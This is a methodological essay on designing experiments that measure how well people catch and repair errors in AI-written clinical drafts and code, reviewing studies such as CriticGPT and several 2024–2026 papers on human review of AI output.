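Comparing two conditions takes more reviews than estimating one rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50 and 60 per cent, an experiment needs about 385 encounters in each condition. At a base rate of 2 per cent in both conditions, that requires more than 38,000 reviews in total. An effect as large as the one Wolfe and colleagues found would need only about 41 encounters in each condition, but at a base rate of 1 per cent, that means 4,100 reviews per condition.

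These calculations also depend on knowing a realistic base rate. Serious errors may occur in 2 per cent of drafts, but errors of any kind are often much more common, as Fox and colleagues found in their audit of AI scribes. A doctor who keeps finding small natural errors in the "clean" drafts may stay alert however few errors the experimenter planted. To create a true 2 per cent condition, someone would first have to proofread thousands of drafts. An experimenter who leaves the natural errors in should at least estimate how many there are, because participants respond to all the errors they notice.

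### Cheaper designs

One way to reduce the number of reviews is to plant a single error late in each person's session. Ninety-six doctors could each read nineteen sound summaries and then one with the altered furosemide dose, for a total of 1,920 reviews. Each doctor would reach the error after a run of sound summaries, as happens with reliable software.

A miss is hard to explain with this design, because by the twentieth summary a doctor may trust the software, be tired or want to go home. To separate these explanations, the experimenter needs a second group that sees the same error in the second summary, and a third that sees it in the twentieth after several obvious mistakes. Each extra group adds to the cost. The design also can't show how good any one doctor is. Once a doctor catches the error, later drafts no longer show how well that doctor reviews when not suspecting errors, because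 the doctor now knows that the software makes mistakes.

Reading times can help interpret the misses. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, searches averaged less than three seconds, and people responded an average of 231 milliseconds faster to the displays leading up to a tool they missed than to those leading up to a tool they found. If doctors who miss the dose have been speeding up since the tenth summary, this suggests they were already checking less before they reached the error.

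Each person can also review one block of drafts at a high base rate and another at a low one. This shows how the same people respond to a change in frequency, but the first block can affect behaviour in the second. In an experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched displays, 10 per cent of which contained a target. When the experimenters inserted 50 more displays, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the targets in the original displays. A later experiment in the same paper traced the benefit of inserted targets to the impression that targets were common.

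Fleck and Mitroff found no systematic effect of block order, but they told participants before each set whether targets would be frequent or rare. Putting the low block first prevents suspicion from carrying over from the high block, but it makes the effect of the base rate hard to separate from the effects of practice and fatigue. The low block also still takes as much effort to run as it would alone.

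Experimenters can also recruit many participants and give each only a few seeded errors. This reduces clustering by person, but the experiment still needs 4,800 reviews in total at a 2 per cent base rate. It also weakens the base rate's influence on behaviour. If each doctor reads ten drafts at a 2 per cent rate, about 82 per cent of the doctors will meet no seeded error. A doctor who sees ten good drafts can't easily tell whether the true rate is 2 per cent or 10, so vigilance will depend on earlier experience with AI and on the instructions.

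The simplest design is to run the whole experiment at 50 per cent prevalence and adjust the result afterwards, but the size of the adjustment is mostly a guess. Suppose reviewers miss 20 per cent of errors at that rate. If the odds of a miss rise as much as they did for Wolfe and colleagues, the adjusted miss rate is 59 per cent. The increase among participants who could correct their answers in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment gives 40 per cent. If text review has no prevalence effect, the miss rate stays at 20 per cent. Applying the proportional increase that Wolfe and colleagues found in the miss rate, rather than in the odds, gives 86 per cent. With possible results from 20 to 86 per cent, the adjustment is not worth much until somebody has measured the prevalence effect on drafts.

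For most budgets, the best compromise is probably a moderate base rate with one error in each altered draft. The experimenter should report the base rate with the catch rate, and warn that people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer.

### What participants are told

Participants who are told nothing about errors are most like people reviewing drafts at work. But when a researcher asks them to check AI letters against charts, they may guess the study's purpose, and some will guess sooner than others. Researchers can partly address this by asking them afterwards what they suspected, though people who have just learned that there were errors may overstate how suspicious they had been.

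A general warning gives participants more similar expectations, but it doesn't make them vigilant. Fleck and Mitroff warned their participants that tools would usually be rare and told them to resist answering "absent" automatically. Those who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31 per cent of the tools when tools were rarest.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a warning much like those now on AI products. People evaluating a model's answers were told that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The researchers used the model's own wrong answers and didn't have to plant errors, because experts had already settled the right answers.

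In the first study, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The model's initial answer, which the researchers had recorded in advance, was right on three of the four. Participants ended up right 71 per cent of the time, significantly below the 75 per cent they would have scored by always adopting the model's initial answer. On each participant's remaining question, where the initial answer was wrong, 72 of the 192 (38 per cent) answered correctly, fewer than the half expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant may just have gone along with it.

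The second study gave people much more opportunity to check. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to each judge 48 of GPT-4's answers, 12 of them wrong, over several weeks. The freelancers estimated the probability that each answer was right, researched it online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final probability. They were right 73 or 74 per cent of the time, depending on the group, which is about what they would have scored by always agreeing with the model. After the research they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. A shorter version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), quotes explanations from several freelancers who had looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and taken that as evidence that it was right.

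These results are discouraging for anyone who relies on a disclaimer and a search engine, but every participant received the same disclaimer, so we can't tell from them how people with no warning, or a stronger one, would have done. The participants were also mostly judging subjects they didn't know. A hospital doctor with the right chart open can check a dose far more easily than a layperson can check a point of evidence law.

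Telling participants an error rate gives the experimenter more control over their expectations, and it can change how many errors they report even when the true rate stays the same. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, 4 per cent of which contained one. After each block of images, one group read that most people miss 20 per cent of cancers and that they were missing about 40 per cent, a made-up figure. They then missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms and did not reliably get better at telling images with cancer from those without. If a stated error rate makes reviewers more suspicious in the same way, both the catch rate and the number of false corrections will rise.

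Telling participants exactly how many letters contain errors can also change how they search. A doctor who knows that 4 of 18 letters are wrong can relax after finding the fourth, or go back and look again after finding only three. Saying that "about a fifth" of the letters contain errors reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

If participants are told to find every error, their catch rate shows what they can do when detection is their only job. It probably overstates what they do when they also have a clinic to run. The instruction may also encourage them to flag anything doubtful. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a more extreme version, in which Taylor and colleagues had people pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not the target was there. The prevalence effect vanished, but it returned when other researchers added a second step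 in which people decided whether the chosen item really was a target. The equivalent for drafts would be to ask a doctor for the most doubtful statement in every letter. That might reveal errors that doctors had noticed but would otherwise have let pass, but it would also produce a false flag in every error-free letter.

Experiments using the four kinds of disclosure therefore measure different things. An experimenter who wants to predict how well reviewers catch errors at work should tell participants what those reviewers are told. If a hospital's software displays a warning above every draft, the experiment should display it too.

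### Time, pay and tools

A time limit can hide the effect of the base rate. In Lijo's model, a rational reviewer checks for longer when errors are more common, but would spend more than five minutes on a draft even at a base rate of 4 per cent. If the experimenter stops everyone at five minutes, the model gives a catch rate of 63 per cent whether the base rate is 4 or 40 per cent, so the base rate appears to make no difference. A limit makes sense if reviewers face the same one at work. Otherwise it is better to let people choose when to stop and record how long they take.

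Forcing people to slow down has not helped much in visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect, one of which forced slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and those also increased false alarms. A minimum reading time for drafts could likewise make people spend longer on each draft without checking it any more thoroughly.

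Paying people for each error they catch is one way to make them try harder. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that higher rewards for rare targets reduced the prevalence effect. But a bonus for catches alone rewards people for flagging everything, so the payment should also penalise false corrections, ideally in proportion to the harm each mistake would do at work. Incentives other than money can also work. Kunar and colleagues found that people missed fewer cancers when the instructions stressed the medical importance of the task.

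The bonuses that Recchia and colleagues offered had little visible effect, though neither study tested them well. In the first study, half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but only if an AI that imitated their questioning became more accurate, and nobody earned it. In the second study, later recruits could earn $15 for each correct answer, on top of $17.50 for completing each question. They were 74 to 75 per cent accurate, compared with 72 to 74 per cent for earlier recruits. However, the instructions had also changed, and the bonus was not randomly assigned.

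The experimenter also has to decide which tools to allow. A lawyer who would look up a citation at work should be able to look it up in the experiment, or the catch rate will measure memory. Recchia and colleagues allowed web searches, banned generative AI and had the freelancers record their screens. A ban on AI is hard to enforce remotely, and a participant who pastes each draft into a chatbot will raise the catch rate with errors the chatbot found.

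Allowing an AI checker is reasonable if reviewers have one at work, but the catch rate then measures the person and the checker together. The wording of the checker's advice also becomes part of the design, since *The message matters* found that changing a computer aid's recommendations affected how people detected rare cancers. An AI checker may not help at all. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the freelancers received a list of questions to research, written by the model whose answers they were judging, and they did no better than the rest. When the model's answer was wrong, experts thought that on average only 39 per cent of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

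## How catches and repairs are scored and compared

The experimenter has to decide which of the reviewers' marks count as catches. Generous and strict rules can give quite different catch rates from the same edits, so the experimenter should write the rules down before looking at any results.

### What counts as a catch

The loosest rule counts any flag on the altered passage as a catch. It is easy to apply, but a reviewer who highlights a whole paragraph gets credit for any error inside it. Flags should therefore have to mark a sentence or a single fact. A stricter rule requires an edit at the right place that bears on the error, so changing "80 mg" to "80 milligrams" wouldn't qualify. The strictest rule requires a correct explanation of what is wrong. This excludes most lucky guesses, but it gives reviewers extra work and may discourage them from raising doubts they can't explain.

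People's recollections of noticing errors are weaker evidence than any of these. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants who had been warned reported afterwards that they had detected errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who hadn't. These answers don't show which errors people noticed, or how many. The experiments listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) measured outcomes that are not interchangeable, including disagreement with the AI, the accuracy of the final decision and error detection rates.

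When an experiment collects ratings, the experimenters have to decide which ratings count as a catch. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed twelve experts an AI system's scores for teaching videos, after replacing some with scores at least two points away on a five-point scale. The experts rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a catch. By this rule, they caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the sound scores. Counting a rating of 3 as a catch would have raised both figures.

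### What counts as a repair

A repair has to leave the passage correct. The table shows how a scoring sheet might treat some awkward cases in the discharge summary, where the experimenter changed the furosemide dose from 40 mg once a day to 80 mg.

| What the reviewer does | Catch? | Repair? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "please check medicines" at the top | No | No | The comment would fit any letter |
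| Writes "80?" beside the dose | Yes | No | Someone else still has to correct it |
| Deletes the dose but leaves the drug | Yes | No | The family doctor needs the dose |
| Changes 80 mg to 40 mg in the mistaken belief that the patient has kidney disease | Yes, with the reason recorded | Yes | The letter is now right |
| Changes "80 mg once a day" to "40 mg twice a day" | Yes | No | The patient would still take 80 mg a day |

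Deleting a faulty sentence repairs a draft only if the draft is complete without it. If the planted error were an invented follow-up appointment, deleting it would fully correct the letter. Deleting the wrong dose turns a commission error into an omission error, because the letter still needs to state the correct dose.

Whether to count a right fix made for a wrong reason depends on the purpose of the experiment. It should count if the experiment measures how safe the finished letters are, but not if it measures whether doctors check the chart. A doctor who halves a wrong dose because of a mistaken belief would have halved a correct dose for the same reason.

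The doctor in the last row noticed the dose error but also changed a frequency that was correct. The scoring rules should specify whether this counts only as a failed repair or also as a false correction.

Repairs are also hard to score when reviewers don't edit the AI's text. In the EduPanel study, experts scored every video themselves before they saw the AI's scores. They then revised their own scores in 21 per cent of encounters with planted errors and 17 per cent of encounters with sound AI scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. However, an expert who was right the first time and rejected a planted score had nothing to repair, so the accuracy of the final scores would be a better measure.

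### Ten errors and two false corrections

Suppose a doctor reviews twenty summaries, ten with one seeded error each and ten clean. The doctor notices seven of the errors and repairs five of them correctly, but also changes two correct statements, each in a different clean summary.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 7 ÷ 10 | 70 per cent |
| Repair rate | 5 ÷ 10 | 50 per cent |
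| Share of caught errors that were repaired | 5 ÷ 7 | 71 per cent |
| Precision, the share of flags and changes aimed at a real error | 7 ÷ 9 | 78 per cent |
| Share of clean drafts with a false correction | 2 ÷ 10 | 20 per cent |

The letters still contain five seeded errors, three that the doctor missed and two that the doctor noticed but didn't properly repair. They also contain two new errors. The review therefore halved the seeded errors but only reduced the total number of wrong statements from ten to seven.

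The two false corrections can look serious or trivial depending on the denominator. The doctor wrongly changed 20 per cent of the clean drafts. But if each summary contains 30 checkable statements, the doctor wrongly changed only two of 590 correct statements, or 0.3 per cent. Experimenters should report the raw counts so that readers can calculate either figure.

A doctor who flagged all 600 statements would have a catch rate of 100 per cent, but fewer than 2 per cent of the flags would mark an error. If the experimenter reported only catch rates, this doctor would rank first.

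Milder over-flagging is harder to recognise. Suppose a colleague flags nine of the ten altered summaries and five of the ten clean ones. Signal detection theory, the statistical model behind much of the research on rare targets, measures how well someone tells bad drafts from good ones by *d*′, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate after converting both to standard deviations on a normal curve:

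First doctor (70 and 20 per cent): *d*′ = 0.524 − (−0.842) ≈ 1.37

Colleague (90 and 50 per cent): *d*′ = 1.282 − 0 ≈ 1.28

The colleague catches more errors by flagging more drafts and shows no sign of better judgement. Ten drafts of each kind are too few to estimate either figure precisely, but even in a large experiment, a reviewer can catch more errors just by flagging more drafts.

Dong and colleagues also report a measure that doesn't depend on the cutoff they chose for a catch. When they compared a planted error with a sound score, the planted error received the lower agreement rating 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

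Precision and recall can also help distinguish better judgment from greater caution. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment on requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. People who had an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate. Their precision generally rose, with no evidence that their recall fell. If the assistant had only made them more cautious, higher precision would normally have come with lower recall.

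### Natural errors and blind grading

When a reviewer changes a passage that had no seeded error, someone has to check the change against the sources and decide whether the original was wrong, right or a matter of taste. Matters of taste shouldn't count as false corrections. The standard needs to be explicit, because Fox and colleagues' error counts depended heavily on how strict their instructions were.

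Agreement among reviewers can't replace this check. One video in the EduPanel study placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All twelve experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI system flagged the mistake. If one expert had also flagged it, a majority vote would have scored that catch as a false alarm.

It is better to give credit for the natural errors that reviewers find separately and leave them out of the main catch rate. Adding them to the answer key would include only those that at least one person caught, which overstates how often people catch natural errors. Suppose five reviewers read a letter containing a natural error that 5 per cent of people notice. There is a 23 per cent chance that at least one of the five finds it, and in those cases an average of 22 per cent of the five will have caught it. The experimenter would then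 overstate the catch rate for this error more than fourfold.

Dong and colleagues did not count six unaltered AI scores as sound because each was more than a point from the right answer. They also discarded eight of their 34 planted errors because the experts did not clearly agree or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This made the answer key more reliable, but it probably also removed some of the hardest errors, so the 44 per cent catch rate may overstate how well people catch errors.

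Graders should not know which condition a draft came from. A grader who expects an AI aid to help may accept a vague query from a doctor who had the aid but reject a similar one from a doctor who didn't. The experimenter can remove the labels, put all the drafts in one format and shuffle them. Graders can also compare each edit with the chart before seeing the answer key, so they don't dismiss an edit just because nobody planted an error there. Having two people grade the same sample independently shows how much the scores depend on the grader.

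Automatic scoring can favour one condition too. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people who answered questions with and without AI assistance. On one set of questions, their software initially discarded 25.8 per cent of the answers from people without assistance because they were typed in formats it didn't recognise. It discarded only 0.08 per cent from one of the assisted groups, whose screens restricted what they could type. On another set, the researchers had about seven answers per question from people without assistance and about three from people with it. They scored the most common answer to each question, so having more answers made the people without assistance look more accurate. The researchers corrected both problems, but either could have been mistaken for an effect of the assistance.

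### Why 80 encounters can count as 42

Suppose twenty reviewers each read four drafts with one seeded error per draft, giving 80 encounters. If the correlation between results from the same reviewer (the intraclass correlation) is 0.3, the correction for clustering is 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9. The 80 encounters then carry about as much information as 80 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 42 independent ones. With a catch rate of 60 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 15 points, compared with 11 if all 80 encounters were treated as independent. Doubling the number of reviewers would raise the effective number of encounters to about 84, while doubling the drafts per reviewer would raise it only to about 52.

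This correction ignores differences between errors. A mixed logistic model handles both:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x* + *u* + *v*

*p* is the probability that a particular reviewer catches a particular error, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a catch. *x* is 1 if the reviewer has an AI aid and 0 otherwise, so β₁ is the effect of the aid. *u* is higher for careful reviewers, and *v* is lower for hard errors. The model treats both as random effects, which means it assumes the reviewers and errors are samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies.

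If β₀ is 0.4, an average reviewer without the aid has a 60 per cent chance of catching an average error. A careful reviewer with *u* = 1 has an 80 per cent chance of catching the same error. For a hard error with *v* = −1, the average reviewer's chance is 35 per cent. If β₁ is 0.5, the aid raises the average reviewer's chance from 60 to 71 per cent on the average error and from 35 to 48 per cent on the hard one.

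An aid may help people catch wrong doses but not missing allergies, so the model should also let the aid's effect vary between errors if there are enough errors to estimate this. An experimenter can include false corrections by adding the sound passages to the data, along with a term for whether a passage contains an error. The experimenter can then test whether an aid makes people better at telling flawed passages from sound ones or just more likely to flag any passage.

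Leaving out either random effect limits the conclusions. Dong and colleagues resampled the videos but not the experts to calculate their uncertainty, so their intervals don't show how much the results might change with twelve different experts. Shi and colleagues resampled both people and questions for their results on individual raters.

### Review compared with no AI draft

A catch rate of 70 per cent doesn't show whether doctors should use AI drafts, because doctors also make mistakes when they write summaries themselves. One useful comparison is with doctors who work from the same chart without a draft. These doctors have no seeded errors to catch, so the experimenter should compare the errors left in both groups' finished summaries, including any the doctors introduced.

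Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used this kind of comparison with professional radiologists and found that giving them AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. Without such a comparison, an improvement can be misleading. In the EduPanel study, the experts' average error on unaltered scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's output. But every expert saw that output before scoring the videos again, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the videos a second time.

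### The same error attributed to a person

Reviewers might miss an error in an AI draft because they defer to AI, or because they would miss it in anyone's work. An experimenter can separate these explanations by showing all the reviewers the same error and telling half of them that a person made it.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five-part exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI grader. Each answer was marked right or wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was right, so the fair mark was 2. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark in either version.

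When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI, a distance about 14 per cent larger. After adjusting for teachers' backgrounds and locations, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the suggested mark was too lenient, there was no significant difference between the labels, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.63 points in the AI's disfavour to 0.41 in its favour. A combined analysis did find that the effect of the label depended on the direction of the error.

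Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect for harsh marks to how able teachers thought the AI was. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have rated the graders partly to justify that choice.

Because the labels were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that attributing an error to AI can change how people respond to it. It is weaker evidence about how well people find errors, because anyone could work out the fair mark from the ticks and crosses. Goulas and colleagues accept that they measured deference rather than oversight under realistic uncertainty. All four groups saw a suggested mark, so the experiment also can't show how much the suggested 5 influenced teachers under either label.

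### Review with and without an aid

To test an AI aid, an experimenter should give everyone the same altered drafts and give the aid to a random half. Overall accuracy isn't enough to judge the result, because an aid can help people when it is right and mislead them when it is wrong.

Shi and colleagues compared people who answered questions unaided with people who saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, an AI model, in random order. The 3,957 questions covered facts, reasoning, bias, deception by AI systems and unsafe actions. The researchers took the most common answer from three people as the group's answer. Groups without Sonnet's suggestions were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and groups with them 61.7 per cent.

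Accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent without assistance to 20.6 per cent with it on questions that Sonnet had got wrong on its own, and rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet had got right. Since Sonnet was right on 65.3 per cent of the questions, the gain added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy and the loss removed about 5.6, leaving it almost unchanged.

A newsletter article by Illingworth (2026), *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, presents these figures as the shares of an AI's mistakes that people caught. But people working alone never saw Sonnet's answers, and the 36.7 per cent is how often they were right on questions that Sonnet had separately got wrong. Even people with assistance may not have seen those mistakes, because the researchers classified questions by the answers Sonnet gave on its own. Sonnet could search the web for two sets of questions when answering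 alone, but not when making suggestions. The errors also arose naturally in answers to questions rather than being seeded in a draft.

Another result is closer to a catch rate. It covers cases where Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. In these cases, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time on a set of questions about deception, and 16 per cent of the time on a set about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred.

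Separating the two kinds of mistake also helps interpret the safety results. When people reviewed detailed plans for household robots with Sonnet's suggestions, they rejected 81.2 per cent of the unsafe plans, down from 89.7 per cent without the suggestions, but their accuracy on safe plans rose. The suggestions may therefore have made people more willing to approve plans in general, without making them worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

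The assistance may not have caused any of these differences, because the researchers ran the conditions in separate online studies and have no record showing that they assigned people at random. An earlier study by an overlapping team also gave a less alarming result. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people a different model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. There was no sign of the large fall that Shi and colleagues found.

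### When the error condition isn't randomised

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) shows how much depends on how people are assigned to conditions. In the study, 56 participants, mostly computer science students, each watched seven short videos and inspected a supposedly AI-generated answer to a question about each one. They then rated their trust in the system and chose whether, on a similar task, they would reject its help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully.

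Only thirteen people were in groups that received deliberately wrong answers, and all of them were in the later of two cohorts. The sixteen people who received AI answers without planted errors were all in the earlier cohort. The later cohort saw the videos in random order, and the earlier one in a fixed order. Ten of the thirteen people in the error groups could inspect a graph of the events in the video, compared with five of the sixteen in the other groups. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the errors, the recruitment period, the order of the videos or the graph.

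Twelve other people in the later cohort weren't in the error groups, but they saw correct answers taken from the dataset rather than ordinary AI answers. They therefore differed from the thirteen in the source of the answers they saw, as well as in whether those answers contained planted errors.

Chiatti and colleagues fitted a mixed logistic model for ordered choices, with a random effect for each participant. After adjusting for trust, cohort, video order and the graph, they estimated that being in an error group multiplied the odds of choosing more delegation by 0.17 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.63). The adjustment can't fully separate the errors from the other differences, because nobody in the later cohort saw ordinary AI answers. It also removes any effect the errors had by lowering trust, which is one of the main ways they might discourage delegation. Chiatti and colleagues treat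 comparisons between conditions as exploratory. They measured what participants intended to do on a future task, not whether participants caught the errors.

The researchers could have avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning people in the later cohort to either ordinary AI answers or answers with planted errors. To measure a catch rate as well, they would have needed to score whether each participant identified the wrong answers.

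## Code review

In code review, a developer reads a proposed change to a program and comments on it before the team accepts it. Code suits error-seeding experiments because an experimenter can often prove a planted bug is real by running the program. Reviewers may be able to run it too, so a catch rate depends on whether they can run the program as well as on how carefully they read.

### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

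OpenAI built CriticGPT to review code, and its study of the model also measured how well people found the same bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the study in full. The AI systems are long out of date, but the study's design and its findings about people are still useful.

At the time, OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on paid contractors' ratings of its answers. A contractor who overlooks a bug may rate the answer highly, and the training then encourages more code like it. McAleese and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI critic could help contractors notice more bugs.

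McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into short pieces of ChatGPT's code, mostly Python, a step they call tampering. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This is a fairly weak filter, because a critic that catches a particular bug 80 per cent of the time will catch it in all three attempts only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), so the bug would pass almost half the time. The researchers didn't enforce the rule strictly either, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and themselves to find.

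Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4 per cent. To score the reviews, contractors compared four reviews of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They were given a description of the planted bug and rated, from 1 to 7, whether each review had pointed it out. Nobody rated their own reviews.

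CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did alone, and raters preferred the models' reviews to the human ones more than 80 per cent of the time. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often kept comments unchanged or deleted them but seldom added any, and they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. On bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, these assisted contractors wrote substantially more complete reviews than unassisted contractors did, and raters preferred the assisted reviews 60 per cent of the time.

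Contractors who worked with CriticGPT contributed mainly by removing its bad comments. CriticGPT's reviews included many more non-existent bugs and trivial complaints than those by unassisted contractors, and reviews by assisted contractors fell in between.

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons why the contractors did worse than the models. In order of importance, the contractors wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example), and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The contractors spent a median of 50 minutes per review, so haste is not an obvious explanation.

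The shortage of comments makes the comparison between people and models harder to interpret. McAleese and colleagues found that a review was more likely to catch a given bug if it made more claims, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from the models flagging too much. Reviews of clean drafts would have helped to measure this.

### Inserted and detected bugs

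McAleese and colleagues used two sets of bugs. People deliberately added the "human inserted" bugs. The "human detected" bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from programming answers where a contractor had given a low rating and pointed out a clear problem.

The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the detected bugs and, on average, more severe. McAleese and colleagues say the inserted bugs were distributed quite differently from natural ones. The detected bugs were natural, but a contractor had already caught each of them once. A catch rate for either set would therefore be a poor estimate of how often people catch ChatGPT's mistakes in general.

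The difference also affected CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on code with inserted bugs. One version learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs, and its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on the detected bugs. Human reviewers trained on inserted bugs might have the same problem, although the study didn't test this.

McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT review a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6 per cent of answers that the first had called flawless.

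The 24 per cent seems to cover only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the critiques may not have helped people find four times as many problems. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all the answers, 24 per cent of the flagged answers would be 6 per cent of the total, the same share that contractors downgraded without critiques. To judge how much the critiques helped, we would need to know how many answers CriticGPT flagged, or have contractors recheck the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques.

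### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

CriticGPT's reviewers were contractors reading AI-written code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025) instead studied professional developers who received AI-written reviews of ordinary programs, mostly from public code collections. The researchers planted 48 issues in six small projects, each with a Java and a Python version, and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers.

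The reviews were split equally among three conditions. Some developers worked from scratch, some started from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), and others started from a review that correctly described every planted issue. The researchers wrote this complete review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was generated automatically.

| | From scratch | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
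|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | Usually 100 per cent |
| Issues of any kind reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Total time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews had identified an average of 42 per cent of the planted issues, so the developers who received them added very few. If they had kept all of these and found half of the rest, as developers working from scratch did, they would have reached about 71 per cent (42 + 0.5 × 58). Either they searched less thoroughly, or the issues ChatGPT missed were also harder for people. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Developers working from scratch commented on 484 different lines between them, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review, who tended to comment only on the lines it had mentioned.

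Developers found as many of the planted issues with ChatGPT's review as without it, so for those issues *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) goes too far when it summarises this result by calling AI reviews counterproductive. The experiment also cannot rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Based on the estimate and standard error that Tufano and colleagues report, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of ChatGPT's review runs from roughly halving the odds of finding an issue to doubling them. If developers find 50 per cent of issues alone, they might find anywhere from about 33 to 66 per cent with the review. Existing comments can also help reviewers. Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, with 85 participants, in which comments already attached to the code drew attention to some kinds of bug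 that reviewers would otherwise have overlooked.

ChatGPT's review led developers to report more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. On a three-point severity scale, two outside developers rated the planted issues 2.2 on average, compared with 1.6 for the additional issues ChatGPT raised. ChatGPT also missed some serious issues, including a function that was meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but used base 8.

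Developers kept an average of 89 per cent of the issues in ChatGPT's reviews, but this doesn't show how many of those issues were valid. They kept practically everything in the complete review, which was the right decision, but they might have done the same with a review that contained mistakes. If the researchers had added a few false comments, they could have measured how well developers check an AI review that is usually right.

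Neither kind of AI review saved time. Developers took longer with one than without, though the differences were not statistically significant.

The 50 per cent figure covers all 48 planted issues, so it is not a catch rate for bugs. About 14 of the issues affected what the program did. The others made it harder to maintain, for example through duplicated code or misleading documentation. Earlier researchers had found roughly the same mix in real code reviews, but most people who worry about faulty AI-written code are worried about issues that affect what the program does. Every program also contained at least one planted issue, which may have raised the figure.

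### Warnings and instructions

Two earlier experiments on security flaws suggest that reviewers often miss problems because they aren't looking for them. Both used code written by people, but the results are relevant to anyone who asks a reviewer to check AI-written code without saying what to look for.

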